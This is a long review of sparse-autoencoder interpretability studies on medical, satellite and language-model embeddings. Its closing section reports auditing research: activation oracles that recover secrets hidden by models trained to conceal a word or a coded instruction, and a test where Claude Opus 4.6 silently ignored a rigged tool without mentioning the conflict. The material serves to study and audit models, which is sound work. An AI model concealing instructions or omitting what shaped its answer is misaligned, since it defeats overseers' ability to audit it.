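The unnamed part might also contain something that the model should not use. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about such shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside, arguing that every neural network has the problem. This is fair in a debate about concept models, but it doesn't help an auditor, who is often looking for such shortcuts. Five hundred unnamed values could include a person's ethnicity as easily as the colour of a bird's wing. The auditor would have to probe the values for ethnicity, then alter whatever the probe found and check whether the model's decision changed.

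## Medical images and patient records

Hospitals can use embeddings of scans, tissue samples and patient records to predict, for example, whether a patient will die in hospital. Four studies from 2026 rewrote such embeddings as SAE features. Some of their results look good, but some of the best figures depend on what information the researchers gave the model and what they compared it with.

### What clinicians, validators and researchers need

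Suppose a model gives a patient in intensive care a 30% risk of dying, and the clinician has to decide whether to treat the patient differently. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, physicians must justify their decisions, notice when a model fails and document their reasoning. A reason such as "raised troponin", a blood sign of heart damage, helps them do this only if it is true of the patient, it increased the predicted risk, and the clinician can check it against the blood results.

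To decide whether the hospital should use the model, a validator needs accuracy figures for the hospital's own patients and scanners, calculated using only information that would be available when the model runs. If the hospital plans to explain a dense model through sparse features, the validator also needs to know how often predictions from the sparse features differ from the dense model's, and for which patients.

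A researcher looking for early signs of disease is less interested in any one prediction and treats features as leads to investigate. A lead can turn out to be false, as long as the researcher finds this out in later tests. But to follow it up, the researcher has to be able to find the same feature in other patients and after retraining the SAE.

### Ten features from a scan

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* uses 909,873 two-dimensional CT and MRI slices from 1,844 scans. It compares BiomedParse, an encoder trained on biomedical images, with DINOv3, an encoder trained on general images. The test images came from three institutions whose scans were not used in training.

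The study reports that BiomedParse's R² (share of variance explained) ranged from 0.890 to 0.941 across 32 SAE settings, while DINOv3's ranged from 0.649 to 0.841. With only ten features, BiomedParse kept up to 87.8% of its downstream performance and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. The R² describes the full sparse code, in which many more than ten features can be active, so ten features don't rebuild 94% of the vector.

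"Performance" here is AUC. BiomedParse's dense vectors scored 0.907, so the ten features, which kept 87.8% of that, scored about 0.80. Guessing scores 0.5, which would count as keeping 55% of the performance. If we count only the AUC above 0.5, ten features kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

These AUCs mean that the dense vectors rank the negative case above the positive one in about 9% of positive-negative pairs, and the ten features do so in about 20%. The tasks were to recognise anatomy, and the dataset excludes scans that show disease, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how many tumours it would miss.

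How much the loss matters to patients depends on which scans it affects. An SAE is trained to reduce its average error, so training does little to encourage a feature for a rare finding. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show an unusual bleed and the dense model detects all ten. A sparse version that misses all ten but otherwise gives the same answers still agrees with the dense model on 99% of scans. The 1% disagreement could instead be on borderline cases that a radiologist would look at twice anyway. The study reports no comparison of dense and sparse predictions for individual patients, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

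Better reconstruction didn't lead to better names either. A model that reads both images and text named the 100 clearest features for each encoder, and a separate run of the same model then tried to pick each feature's name from five options. It picked correctly for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, while guessing would get about 20 right. The study shows one search by description, for an abdominal CT of an elderly patient, and BiomedParse's features returned chest images.

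### Records that already contain the outcome

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, worked with coded patient records. Their encoder, FlatASCEND, reads a record as a sequence of events, such as a high troponin result or a prescription for metformin, and learns to predict the next event. At each event it produces a vector of 384 numbers, which the sparse autoencoder turns into 3,072 features, 16 of which are active.

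To predict death, they averaged the features over all of a patient's events and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They did the same with the dense vectors, and fitted a third model to counts of each type of event. The eICU and MIMIC-IV datasets cover intensive care, and INSPECT covers outpatients. The figures are AUCs.

| Dataset | Part of the record used | SAE features | Dense vectors | Event counts |
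|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | One year, with a three-year outcome | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

SAE features win on every dataset when the models can read the whole record and lose on all of them when they can't, because the end of a record often reveals the outcome. For example, a doctor orders comfort care because the patient is dying, so a model that reads the order is recognising a death more than predicting one. Sainsbury and colleagues call this data leakage, which is a different problem from a named feature carrying information that its name doesn't describe. A hospital needs the prediction while treatment can still change, so the relevant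 test is on shorter windows of the record.

Including the end of the record also improves results with the dense vectors, but it helps more with the SAE features. This is probably because the SAE sets most features to zero at each event, before averaging. Suppose a stay has 100 events, one of which is a comfort care order. A feature specific to such orders might be 5 at that event and 0 at the others. Its average is 0.05, compared with exactly 0 for every patient without an order, and a linear model can easily use the difference. If a dense coordinate also rises by 5 at the order, its average shifts by the same 0.05, but this shift is hard to detect if the average normally varies by 0.2 between patients.

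Sainsbury and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the SAE keeps large activations for distinct events and discards the small ones that encode amounts. Their results for length of stay support this. On INSPECT, the dense vectors explained 67% of its variation and the SAE features 13%, although the SAE had reconstructed 85% of the variance in the vectors.

Sainsbury and colleagues also found that raising the number of active features from 16 to 128 increased the SAE's AUC for death from 0.929 to 0.960, and they treat this as evidence that sparse features suit discrete outcomes. But this test used whole records, so the increase may only mean that the SAE got better at detecting deaths already evident in the records. The records include a marker for death, which they removed from the event counts, but they don't mention removing it from the sequences used for the other two models.

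In the shorter windows, the drop in performance from using SAE features is 0.009 on eICU, well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and 0.078 on MIMIC-IV. The drop on INSPECT is larger still but is based on only 41 deaths. On both MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, SAE features also did worse than event counts. A count of high troponin results is easier to understand than any SAE feature, so a hospital that wanted a readable model for these patients would do better to start with the counts.

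The feature names also need to be read with care. The feature that best predicted death in MIMIC-IV is called "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis" (leukocytosis is a high white-cell count). High troponin results account for only 30% of its activations, so a clinician who sees this feature in an explanation still has to check whether the patient's troponin was raised.

Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether some of the features do what their names suggest. Warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, raises a measure of clotting time called INR, and the patient histories that FlatASCEND generates show this effect. The researchers switched off or turned down features associated with high INR, which should have weakened the effect. To preserve the residual, they kept the original vector and added only the change caused by the edit, instead of replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction. This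 reduced the noise by a factor of about 86.

The effect weakened in three of four experiments and grew in the fourth, but every change was within the range produced by editing random sets of features. With 200 patients and at most 20 random sets per experiment, the test may have been too weak to detect a real effect. There is not yet good evidence that these features control what their names describe.

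### A change of scanner

A model can also learn the appearance of a particular scanner. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this information from vectors of prostate tissue images before predicting whether the cancer would return within five years. All the images come from their own collection, so the study tests changes in scanner and tissue preparation, but not a move to another hospital.

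The researchers had images of the same tissue from two scanners, A and B. They trained a linear classifier on 3,840 SAE features to distinguish the scanners, and treated the features that most strongly indicated scanner B as scanner features. They set these to zero and trained the relapse model on images from scanner A alone. The table gives the relapse model's average AUC, multiplied by 100, on the two scanners and on four sets of images with preparations that were not in the training data for the SAE or the classifiers.

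| Input to the relapse model | Scanners A and B | Unseen preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All SAE features | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| SAE without 256 scanner features | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| SAE without 3,500 scanner features | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The dense model's score dropped 7 points on the unseen preparations. Converting the vectors to SAE features didn't reduce the drop, and removing 3,500 of those features recovered less than one point. The dense vectors remained the best input on one of the four sets.

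Even that small gain is hard to interpret. Witte and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they indicated scanner B. If the ranking also included features that indicated scanner A, the 340 remaining features were the ones most typical of scanner A. The four unseen sets appear from their labels to be variants of the scanner A images, which may be why the remaining features suited them.

A hospital would also struggle to choose how many features to remove, because the best number was 256 for the familiar scanners and 3,500 for the unseen preparations. To find the best number for its own new scanner, it would need images from patients whose outcomes it already knew, and these outcomes take five years to observe.

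Witte and colleagues measured how much the vectors cluster by relapse rather than by the source of the image. Removing scanner features improved this measure steadily. As a control, they also removed random features, which barely changed the measure until about 1,000 were gone. The chosen features therefore carry information about the scanner. The gain in relapse prediction needs the same control, because a linear model with 340 inputs can generalise better than one with 3,840, whichever inputs are kept.

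### Combining scans, reports and blood tests

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used SAEs to look for early signs of disease in 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They used a separate encoder and SAE for each of three data types (the scans, the radiologists' written reports and laboratory values), then joined the resulting features into one list of 4,285. Keeping the data types separate shows which one each feature comes from, but it can miss patterns that appear only when the data are combined from the start.

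They then tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that patients first received one to four years after the scan, leaving out anyone who already had the diagnosis. The gap of at least a year guards against the problem with end-of-stay records, although Holland and colleagues acknowledge that a disease may have been present before anyone recorded it. They tested 604,185 pairs and required a p-value below 0.05 divided by that number. This left 4,463 associations, involving 397 features.

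Without retraining, the same SAEs reproduced 69.3% of the associations in new patients from the original hospital and 74.3% at a community hospital with a much larger sample. At the Mayo Clinic, where the test covered only the scans and reports, the figure was 54.7%.

A single list of all the features is most useful for checking alternative explanations. For instance, fluid in the abdomen may seem to predict liver cancer because cirrhosis causes both. Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other features. Only 26.8% of the associations remained in the original patients. A scan feature for fluid in the abdomen had 68 associations before adjustment and 14 after. The result depends partly on which features count as alternative explanations, and Holland and colleagues chose the cut-off for counting them by inspection.

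A language model named each feature, then used only the name to sort 40 other patients by whether they activated the feature. A feature counted as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of them correctly. This was true of 88.6% of the report features but only 52.5% of the scan features. The model named scan features from the written reports, so it could not name things that radiologists don't usually write down. One unnamed scan feature was associated with later sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans themselves, they saw badly swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid.

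Another scan feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. Nobody has fully described the feature yet. It may be the study's most interesting result for researchers, but clinicians could do little with it, because telling a patient they have feature I87 explains no more than giving them a coordinate number.

Holland and colleagues also show how the features could explain one patient's prediction, a 74.9% risk of chronic kidney disease. The feature with the third-largest contribution is named "Elevated hemoglobin / hematocrit", but the patient's data also activate features named for anaemia, which means low haemoglobin. These could both be true, since the laboratory data cover a year, or one of the names could be wrong for this patient. A clinician would have to check the blood results to find out, even if the features had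 a good reproduction rate across hospitals.

### Random encoders and random dictionaries

The CT and MRI study repeated its analysis on an encoder with random weights, and SAEs reconstructed that encoder's vectors well too. Other measures need the same control, because a result that is just as good with random weights isn't evidence of anything the encoder learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways, trained SAEs on each version, and had a language model name 100 features per SAE. That model then used each name to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores were about as high for random models as for trained ones.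 They fell close to chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas, while in the random models they mostly still responded to one or a few particular words. A feature name such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing, because it describes the input. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE's interpretation of a random model may be correct in such cases.

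Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier results that contrast with their own. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that naming scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer models. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because many concepts in language appear rarely, a pattern already present in the text. The control may therefore give different results for different kinds of data, which is a reason to run it each time.

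This affects the feature names in the CT and MRI study. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* leaves the random encoder out of the naming test on the grounds that its features lack meaning. But Heap and colleagues found that features from random models can pass such tests, so it is not enough to compare the 83 correct names out of 100 with the 20 expected from guessing. The study did include the random encoder when it measured how consistently each feature's top images showed the same organs. DINOv3 scored 0.356 to 0.714 and the random encoder 0.038 to 0.202. BiomedParse scored 0.036 to 0.394, so its worst settings did no better than the random encoder.

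Another control is a random dictionary, which keeps the trained encoder but replaces the SAE's learned directions with random ones. This separates the information already in the encoder's vectors from the contribution of the SAE. For FlatASCEND's vectors of 384 numbers, the dot products with 3,072 random directions will almost certainly contain everything in the original vector, so a classifier using them can match one using the dense vectors even though the directions are meaningless. Keeping only the largest values loses some of this information, but it is hard to say how much without testing. High accuracy from a sparse code therefore doesn't show that its features are good. The comparison is worthwhile because, in Bhalla and colleagues' work on CLIP, a vocabulary of real words often rebuilt image vectors no better than random directions did.

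### Dense probes and retraining

Researchers should also fit the same simple model to the original vectors, as Sainsbury and colleagues did. This dense probe shows how much accuracy the sparse code loses. It can also show whether a conclusion drawn from SAE features depends on the SAE.

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 image encoders on how well groups of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features tracked the locations of 52 cell types in slices of tissue. The researchers located the cells by measuring gene activity in the same slices, which is a stronger check on a feature's meaning than a language model's interpretation. The eight encoders trained on tissue images scored 0.299 to 0.371, and the three trained on ordinary images scored 0.214 to 0.232. A probe trained on the dense vectors ranked the encoders in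 nearly the same order, agreeing on 50 of the 55 pairs for the 27 cell types used in that comparison.

Vilars and colleagues also trained five SAEs per encoder from different random starting points, or seeds, and report that the ranking was stable. Individual features are much less stable. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained their SAE three times on INSPECT, only 21% of the features had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in all three runs. The figure was 42% in the encoder's first layer, where features mostly correspond to single events. They cite 30% from earlier work on language models. Delisle and Tan's results range from almost no recurrence to about 90% for the most important features, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model.

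These findings are compatible. Vilars and colleagues group similar features before averaging over many cell types, so individual features can change while the total stays the same. A stable overall accuracy is therefore little evidence that a particular feature will reappear. Glyph's reproduction rates aren't evidence of this either, because Holland and colleagues used the same trained SAEs at every hospital.

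A feature that disappears after retraining may still be accurate. One SAE might divide heart failure by severity and another by cause, and both sets of features could be true of the same patient. A clinician can check either set against the record. But a hospital that retrains its SAE could give the same patient different reasons for an unchanged prediction, so it should keep the SAE version that produced each explanation. Researchers should meet a stricter standard by retraining the SAE several times before presenting a feature as a discovery about the disease.

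## Satellite embeddings released as data

People who map crops or forests from Google's satellite embeddings download finished vectors. They can't edit the input, encode it again and see whether the prediction changes, as a hospital that runs its own encoder can with a patient's record. Several groups have tried to work out what the vectors mean without running the model that produced them.

### Sixty-four numbers for each pixel

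AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google and Google DeepMind, summarises a year of satellite observations as a vector of 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. Google publishes these vectors as the Satellite Embedding dataset, with one set for each year from 2017 to 2024. A map-maker can train a small classifier on the vectors for a few thousand fields with recorded crops, then use it to predict crops in the rest of the country.

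According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder treats the images of a place like a video and condenses them into one unit-length vector. During training, other networks learned to reconstruct many kinds of data from that vector, including optical and radar images, laser measurements from space, surface temperature, climate records and elevation. But the encoder uses only optical and radar images from the Landsat, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites to produce the published vectors, so any climate information in them is inferred from those images.

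*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, a study of Moroccan farmland, instead lists laser and climate data among the inputs at this stage. Anyone with the encoder could settle this by checking which inputs it accepts, but the vectors alone don't show where their information came from.

The encoder also looks at the area around each pixel, so felling a wood could change the vector for the field next to it.

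### What the vectors alone can't show

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings* classifies AlphaEarth as a source of precomputed embeddings and contrasts it with open models such as OlmoEarth, which the paper's researchers ran on satellite images themselves. All the AlphaEarth studies discussed here used the published vectors.

Suppose a map made from these vectors labels an orchard as forest, and the farmer asks why. An investigator with the encoder could remove the spring images or blank out the neighbouring woodland, encode the orchard again, and see whether the label changed. Without the encoder, nobody can trace the label to a season, a nearby plot or a faulty image, or calculate what the vector would have been if the trees had stood further apart.

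An investigator can still build explanations from the vector by fitting probes, training an SAE, splitting a linear score into parts, or editing the vector to see how the classifier responds. But an edited vector may not correspond to any place on Earth.

Real changes to the land offer a partial workaround. If the farmer cleared part of the orchard in 2022, the investigator can compare the vectors for 2021 and 2023. The weather and the available images will also have changed between those years, so the comparison should include nearby orchards that stayed the same.

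### Dictionaries of dimensions

Because Google has fixed the coordinates for this release, researchers can try to compile a dictionary of them. Rahman did so for the continental United States, using points about 2.75 km apart. According to *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman matched dimensions to environmental variables using rank correlations and two kinds of non-linear model. The matches were stable, with an average correlation of 0.963 between years.

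Benavides-Martínez, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, looked for dimensions that identify types of land cover. They ran more than 130,000 experiments around the world. In each one, they trained a classifier on a rectangle of land to distinguish one class, such as water, from everything else, using labels from a European Space Agency map. They ranked the 64 dimensions by how much the classifier relied on them, then retrained it on the top dimension alone, the top two, and so on up to 30. They recorded how many dimensions it needed on average to reach 98% of its performance with all 64.

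| Land cover | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Water | 2 |
| Mangroves | 4 |
| Built-up land | 5 |
| Tree cover | 6 |
| Herbaceous wetland | 7 |
| Cropland | 8 |
| Bare land, grassland | 10 each |
| Shrubland, moss and lichen | 12 each |

The study gives no count for snow and ice, but its lists of dimensions imply five. In those lists, 20 dimensions are "specialists" that matter for a single class, 23 matter for several, and the researchers could not identify a role for the other 21.

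The 98% figure shows that a few well-chosen dimensions are enough in each area, which is useful for saving computation, but not that the same few are enough everywhere. Each experiment appears to rank the dimensions afresh, so the top two in Finland may not be the top two in Brazil. A64, the specialist for water, was among the top two in only 14% of the water experiments. That is well above the 3% expected by chance, but far too low for A64 to be a general water detector.

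The names are also uncertain because Benavides-Martínez and colleagues chose them after seeing which classes each dimension was useful for. For a shared dimension, they looked for a property its classes share or, if they found none, places where the classes occur together. A53 was useful for mangroves and for moss or lichen, so they named it "Extreme conditions". This could be right, but almost any two kinds of land have something in common. They describe the names as approximations that depend on the task, and leave checking them against physical measurements to future work.

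Combining two dictionaries requires checking how each numbers the dimensions. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number them from A01 to A64, while Rahman and the Moroccan study number them from A00 to A63. In Morocco, A25 tracked a radar signal related to plant structure. A reader who looked up A25 in Benavides-Martínez and colleagues' land-cover study would find a wetland specialist. If the numbering is off by one, the right entry is A26, a shrubland specialist.

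### Information that no coordinate names

A dictionary that gives a meaning for each dimension can describe the vectors poorly even when they contain a lot of information. Rahman found that models given all 64 numbers could reconstruct 14 of 26 environmental variables with an R² above 0.90, and temperature and elevation with an R² of about 0.97. R² fell by only 0.017 on average when the models were tested on two-degree blocks of land excluded from training.

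Single dimensions do much worse. In the Moroccan study, A38 had a rank correlation of −0.72 with an index of vegetation moisture, and A49 had one of 0.72 to 0.73 with an index of greenness. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in the rankings. The two studies cover different places and variables, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the size of the gap.

Such a gap can arise when moisture is spread across several coordinates. Suppose moisture is the sum of n independent coordinates with equal variance. A linear probe that uses all of them recovers moisture perfectly, but each coordinate's correlation with moisture is only 1/√n. This correlation is 0.71 with two coordinates, close to the Moroccan figures, and 0.25 with 16. Labeling the first coordinate "moisture" in a dictionary would leave out half of the variance in moisture in the first case and 94% in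 the second.

The same name would also be inaccurate if the dimension responded to other things as well. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* compared each AlphaEarth dimension with existing maps of land cover, soil and landforms, sorted into 20 groups of concepts. It counted a dimension as aligned with a group if the dimension's value alone could separate one of the group's classes from other land with an AUC of at least 0.65. The typical dimension was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups.

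Some responses don't correspond to any class. In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) used a method from neuroscience for finding what makes a neuron fire. For each dimension, they averaged land-cover maps of the areas around many pixels, giving more weight to pixels where the dimension had a high value. Dimension 47 responded to water, but it was also positive at the northern edges of woods and negative at the southern edges, so calling it a "woodland" dimension would give the wrong sign at one of the two edges.

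In a sample of only 100 places in the United Kingdom, nine types of land cover and elevation together explained 46% of the variation in the embeddings on average. The best combinations of dimensions raised this to 60%. The unexplained variation still showed detailed spatial patterns, so some of it may be meaningful.

An annual vector may also lose information about timing within the year. The Moroccan researchers classified farmland as bare soil, seasonal crops, trees, or trees mixed with crops. With their best classifier, AlphaEarth vectors reached an accuracy of 0.91, while monthly satellite data reached 0.93 to 0.94. They attribute the monthly data's advantage to seasonal growth patterns. That is plausible, but the monthly data also covered three years, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

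### Adding and subtracting places

In some older word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If AlphaEarth's vectors worked this way, a planner could add a "wetter" direction to a field's vector and find out what the field would look like with more rain. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry* tested this idea in three ways on the US data:

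- The researchers moved a place's vector in the direction associated with one property, such as rainfall, and looked up the real place with the nearest vector.
- They replaced the part of one place's vector most closely related to a property with the corresponding part from another place.
- They applied the difference between a dry place and a similar wet one to a third place, as in the example with "king" and "queen".

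Precision was poor in all three experiments. Using linear probes to find better directions, whether for the whole country, a region or a small neighbourhood, didn't fix this.

The reason seems to be that directions change meaning from place to place. For 10,000 places, the researchers took the 100 nearest vectors and found the direction in which they varied most. The absolute cosine between this local direction and the direction of greatest variation for the whole country averaged 0.17, compared with about 0.10 for two random directions in 64 dimensions. If the local direction for "wetter" were as weakly aligned with the national one, a step of length 1 along the national direction would move the vector only 0.17 along the local direction and 0.99 at right angles to it.

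This is compatible with Rahman's finding that all 64 numbers together reveal temperature or elevation accurately. A formula that gives the right value for the vectors of real places is enough to read a property, but changing the property requires the new vector to belong to a place that is otherwise the same, which an accurate formula does not guarantee. For some changes, no such place may exist. Extra rain, for example, usually brings different vegetation. Part of the failure could therefore come from geography rather than the embedding.

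Adding a direction to a vector is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if the land changed. Searching for similar vectors works better, because the study found that the places this search retrieved were physically similar across most of the embedding space. An investigator could show the farmer real places whose vectors resemble the orchard's and check whether they are orchards or forests.

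### Sparse features from AlphaEarth and Tessera

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings* trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and on Tessera, a similar dataset with 128 numbers per pixel. Tessera's encoder uses a year of optical and radar measurements for each pixel, without data from neighbouring pixels. The researchers trained the SAEs on vectors for the year 2024 from about 100,000 patches of land, each 640 metres across, and tested them on another 100,000 patches of the same size. Their main SAEs had 1,024 features, with about 16 active for each pixel.

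The table shows how much of the variance each method explained with about 16 values per pixel. Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| SAE with a penalty on the code | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| The 16 largest principal components for each pixel | 88% | 72% |
| SAE with a random dictionary | 77.5% | 53.4% |
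| The same 16 principal components for all pixels | 69.6% | 51.9% |

The trained SAEs reconstruct both datasets best, but about half to two thirds of their advantage over the last row comes simply from choosing different components for different pixels. Sixteen values are a quarter of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions but only an eighth of Tessera's 128, so the lower figures for Tessera don't show that it is harder to decompose.

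The meaning of the features is less clear. In a version of the SAE called Matryoshka, 80% of the working AlphaEarth features aligned with none of the 20 concept groups, and only 8% aligned with exactly one. The combined figure, 88% aligned with at most one group, can therefore overstate how much more readable the features are than raw dimensions, which typically align with 12 groups.

The test is hard for any sparse feature to pass. If a feature is active on a share p of the pixels in a class and never elsewhere, its AUC is ½ + p/2, so it must be active on at least 30% of the class to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. An SAE with a random dictionary scored 89% on the same measure, so the high score comes from sparsity, not from what the SAE learned. On Tessera, the trained SAE scored 93% and the random one 97%.

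The most specific features were not the best detectors either. For the groups that the researchers examined in detail, the chosen SAE features had an average AUC of 0.75, against 0.84 for the chosen raw dimensions. But the SAE features were much less likely to respond to other groups, which makes their meaning clearer.

The features did pick up finer spatial detail than the raw dimensions. On AlphaEarth, 23% to 32% of a typical feature's variation occurred within a 640-metre patch, compared with 9% for a raw dimension. Both figures were higher on Tessera, at 42% to 49% for a feature and 21% for a raw dimension, perhaps because its encoder treats each pixel separately. The random dictionary again produced a similar result.

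Many features are tied to one part of the world. Three AlphaEarth features were active mainly on woody vegetation. One had 80% of its 2,000 strongest patches in a tropical rainforest climate, another had 91% in subarctic or continental climates, and the third was strongest in dry savanna and shrubland. When the researchers divided forest patches into compact areas at random, the divisions matched maps of biomes and natural vegetation about as well as the features did, so the match is weak evidence that the SAE discovered three types of vegetation. A feature named "rainforest" might be closer to "forest near the equator".

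The experiments provide much stronger evidence for reconstruction than for the truth of the claims. They also didn't test whether changing a named feature changes a map in the way you would expect from its name.

### Relying on a map in a new region

The regional features cause problems when a model trained in one region is applied in another. In one test, the researchers trained linear models to predict tree height in Europe, then used them on the rest of the world. The model using dense AlphaEarth vectors had an R² of 0.34, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for those using SAE features. When they trained on the other continents and predicted Europe, the R² was 0.68 with dense vectors and 0.66 to 0.68 with SAE features. The SAE models trained on Europe probably did worse because features for tropical forests are rarely active there, so the models couldn't learn what those features imply about tree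 height.

A dictionary compiled in one region carries a similar risk. Rahman's tests on new blocks of land were all within the United States, so they don't show that the entries hold in Morocco. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues sampled the whole world, but they warn that a dimension's role may shift within a particular region. An auditor should check the relevant entries in either dictionary against local measurements before using them.

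A map user can also measure how far each new pixel's vector is from the vectors of the training examples, and trust predictions for distant pixels less. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* tried this with SAE features. For tree height on AlphaEarth, distances between sparse codes ranked a model's errors better than distances between dense vectors in 77 of 88 tests, but for elevation they did so in only 41. A random sparse code worked about as well as the trained one for tree height, so the improvement didn't depend on meaningful features. With Europe as the new region, 11.5% of pixels were too unfamiliar to trust by one kind of distance but not by the other, and the researchers suggest checking those pixels first.

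Measuring distance won't catch every failure. If two regions have similar vectors but trees of different heights, a model trained in one will make wrong predictions in the other, even though the new pixels' vectors are close to those it was trained on. Only local measurements can detect this error.

High accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The Moroccan researchers mapped the same area of about 1,000 km² twice, once from AlphaEarth vectors and once from ordinary satellite measurements. The maps had overall accuracies of 0.85 and 0.86, but the AlphaEarth map showed 298 km² of trees and the other showed 146 km². They must disagree on at least 152 km², about 15% of the area. The accuracy figures come from surveyed farm fields, which may not represent the land between them. An auditor certifying the tree cover couldn't tell from the dimension names which map was right, but could find out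 by visiting a random sample of the places where the maps differ.

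## Language-model activations translated into prose

Auditors of a language model can often run it and record its activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Users of AlphaEarth's vectors can't run the model that produced them. Activations are no easier to read than other dense embeddings, so several research groups have trained language models to translate activations into English. The translations are easier to read than a list of SAE features but harder to check.

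### Why an auditor would want activations in words

An activation is the vector that one layer of a language model outputs for one token. In the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, this vector has 3,584 numbers. It depends on the token and the preceding text, and the remaining layers use it to predict what comes next. The earlier layers therefore act as an encoder and the later ones as a downstream model, although the later ones also use the activations of other tokens.

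A model's written answer can leave out information that shaped it. In one test from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An auditor can't tell from this answer why the model disregarded the tool. An SAE could list the features active at each token, but the auditor would still have to work out how they relate, which a sentence could state directly.

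### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the placeholder's own vector h:

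h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer the activation came from, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. The oracle's remaining layers process the altered vector as they would process a word.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about instructions. The activations came from conversations in which an assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about that behaviour.
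- Yes/no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive.
- Prediction of nearby text. The oracle received activations for up to 20 tokens and had to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

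Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In a game called Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never write it. The oracle was not trained on activations from these versions, and the prompts didn't contain the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every method that uses a model's internals. On three of the four, they also matched or beat every method that only prompts the model and reads its replies.

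A score of 21% is impressive when the secret could be almost any word, but about four in five answers were still wrong, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which to believe. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on less varied data, simply rewording the question shifted scores by as much as 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

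### Rewarding a description for rebuilding the vector

An oracle also needs someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works like an SAE but with English text in place of the sparse code. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this loss as small as possible over many activations, each scaled to length 1:

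loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the step where it samples each word. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and earns a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild the vector more accurately.

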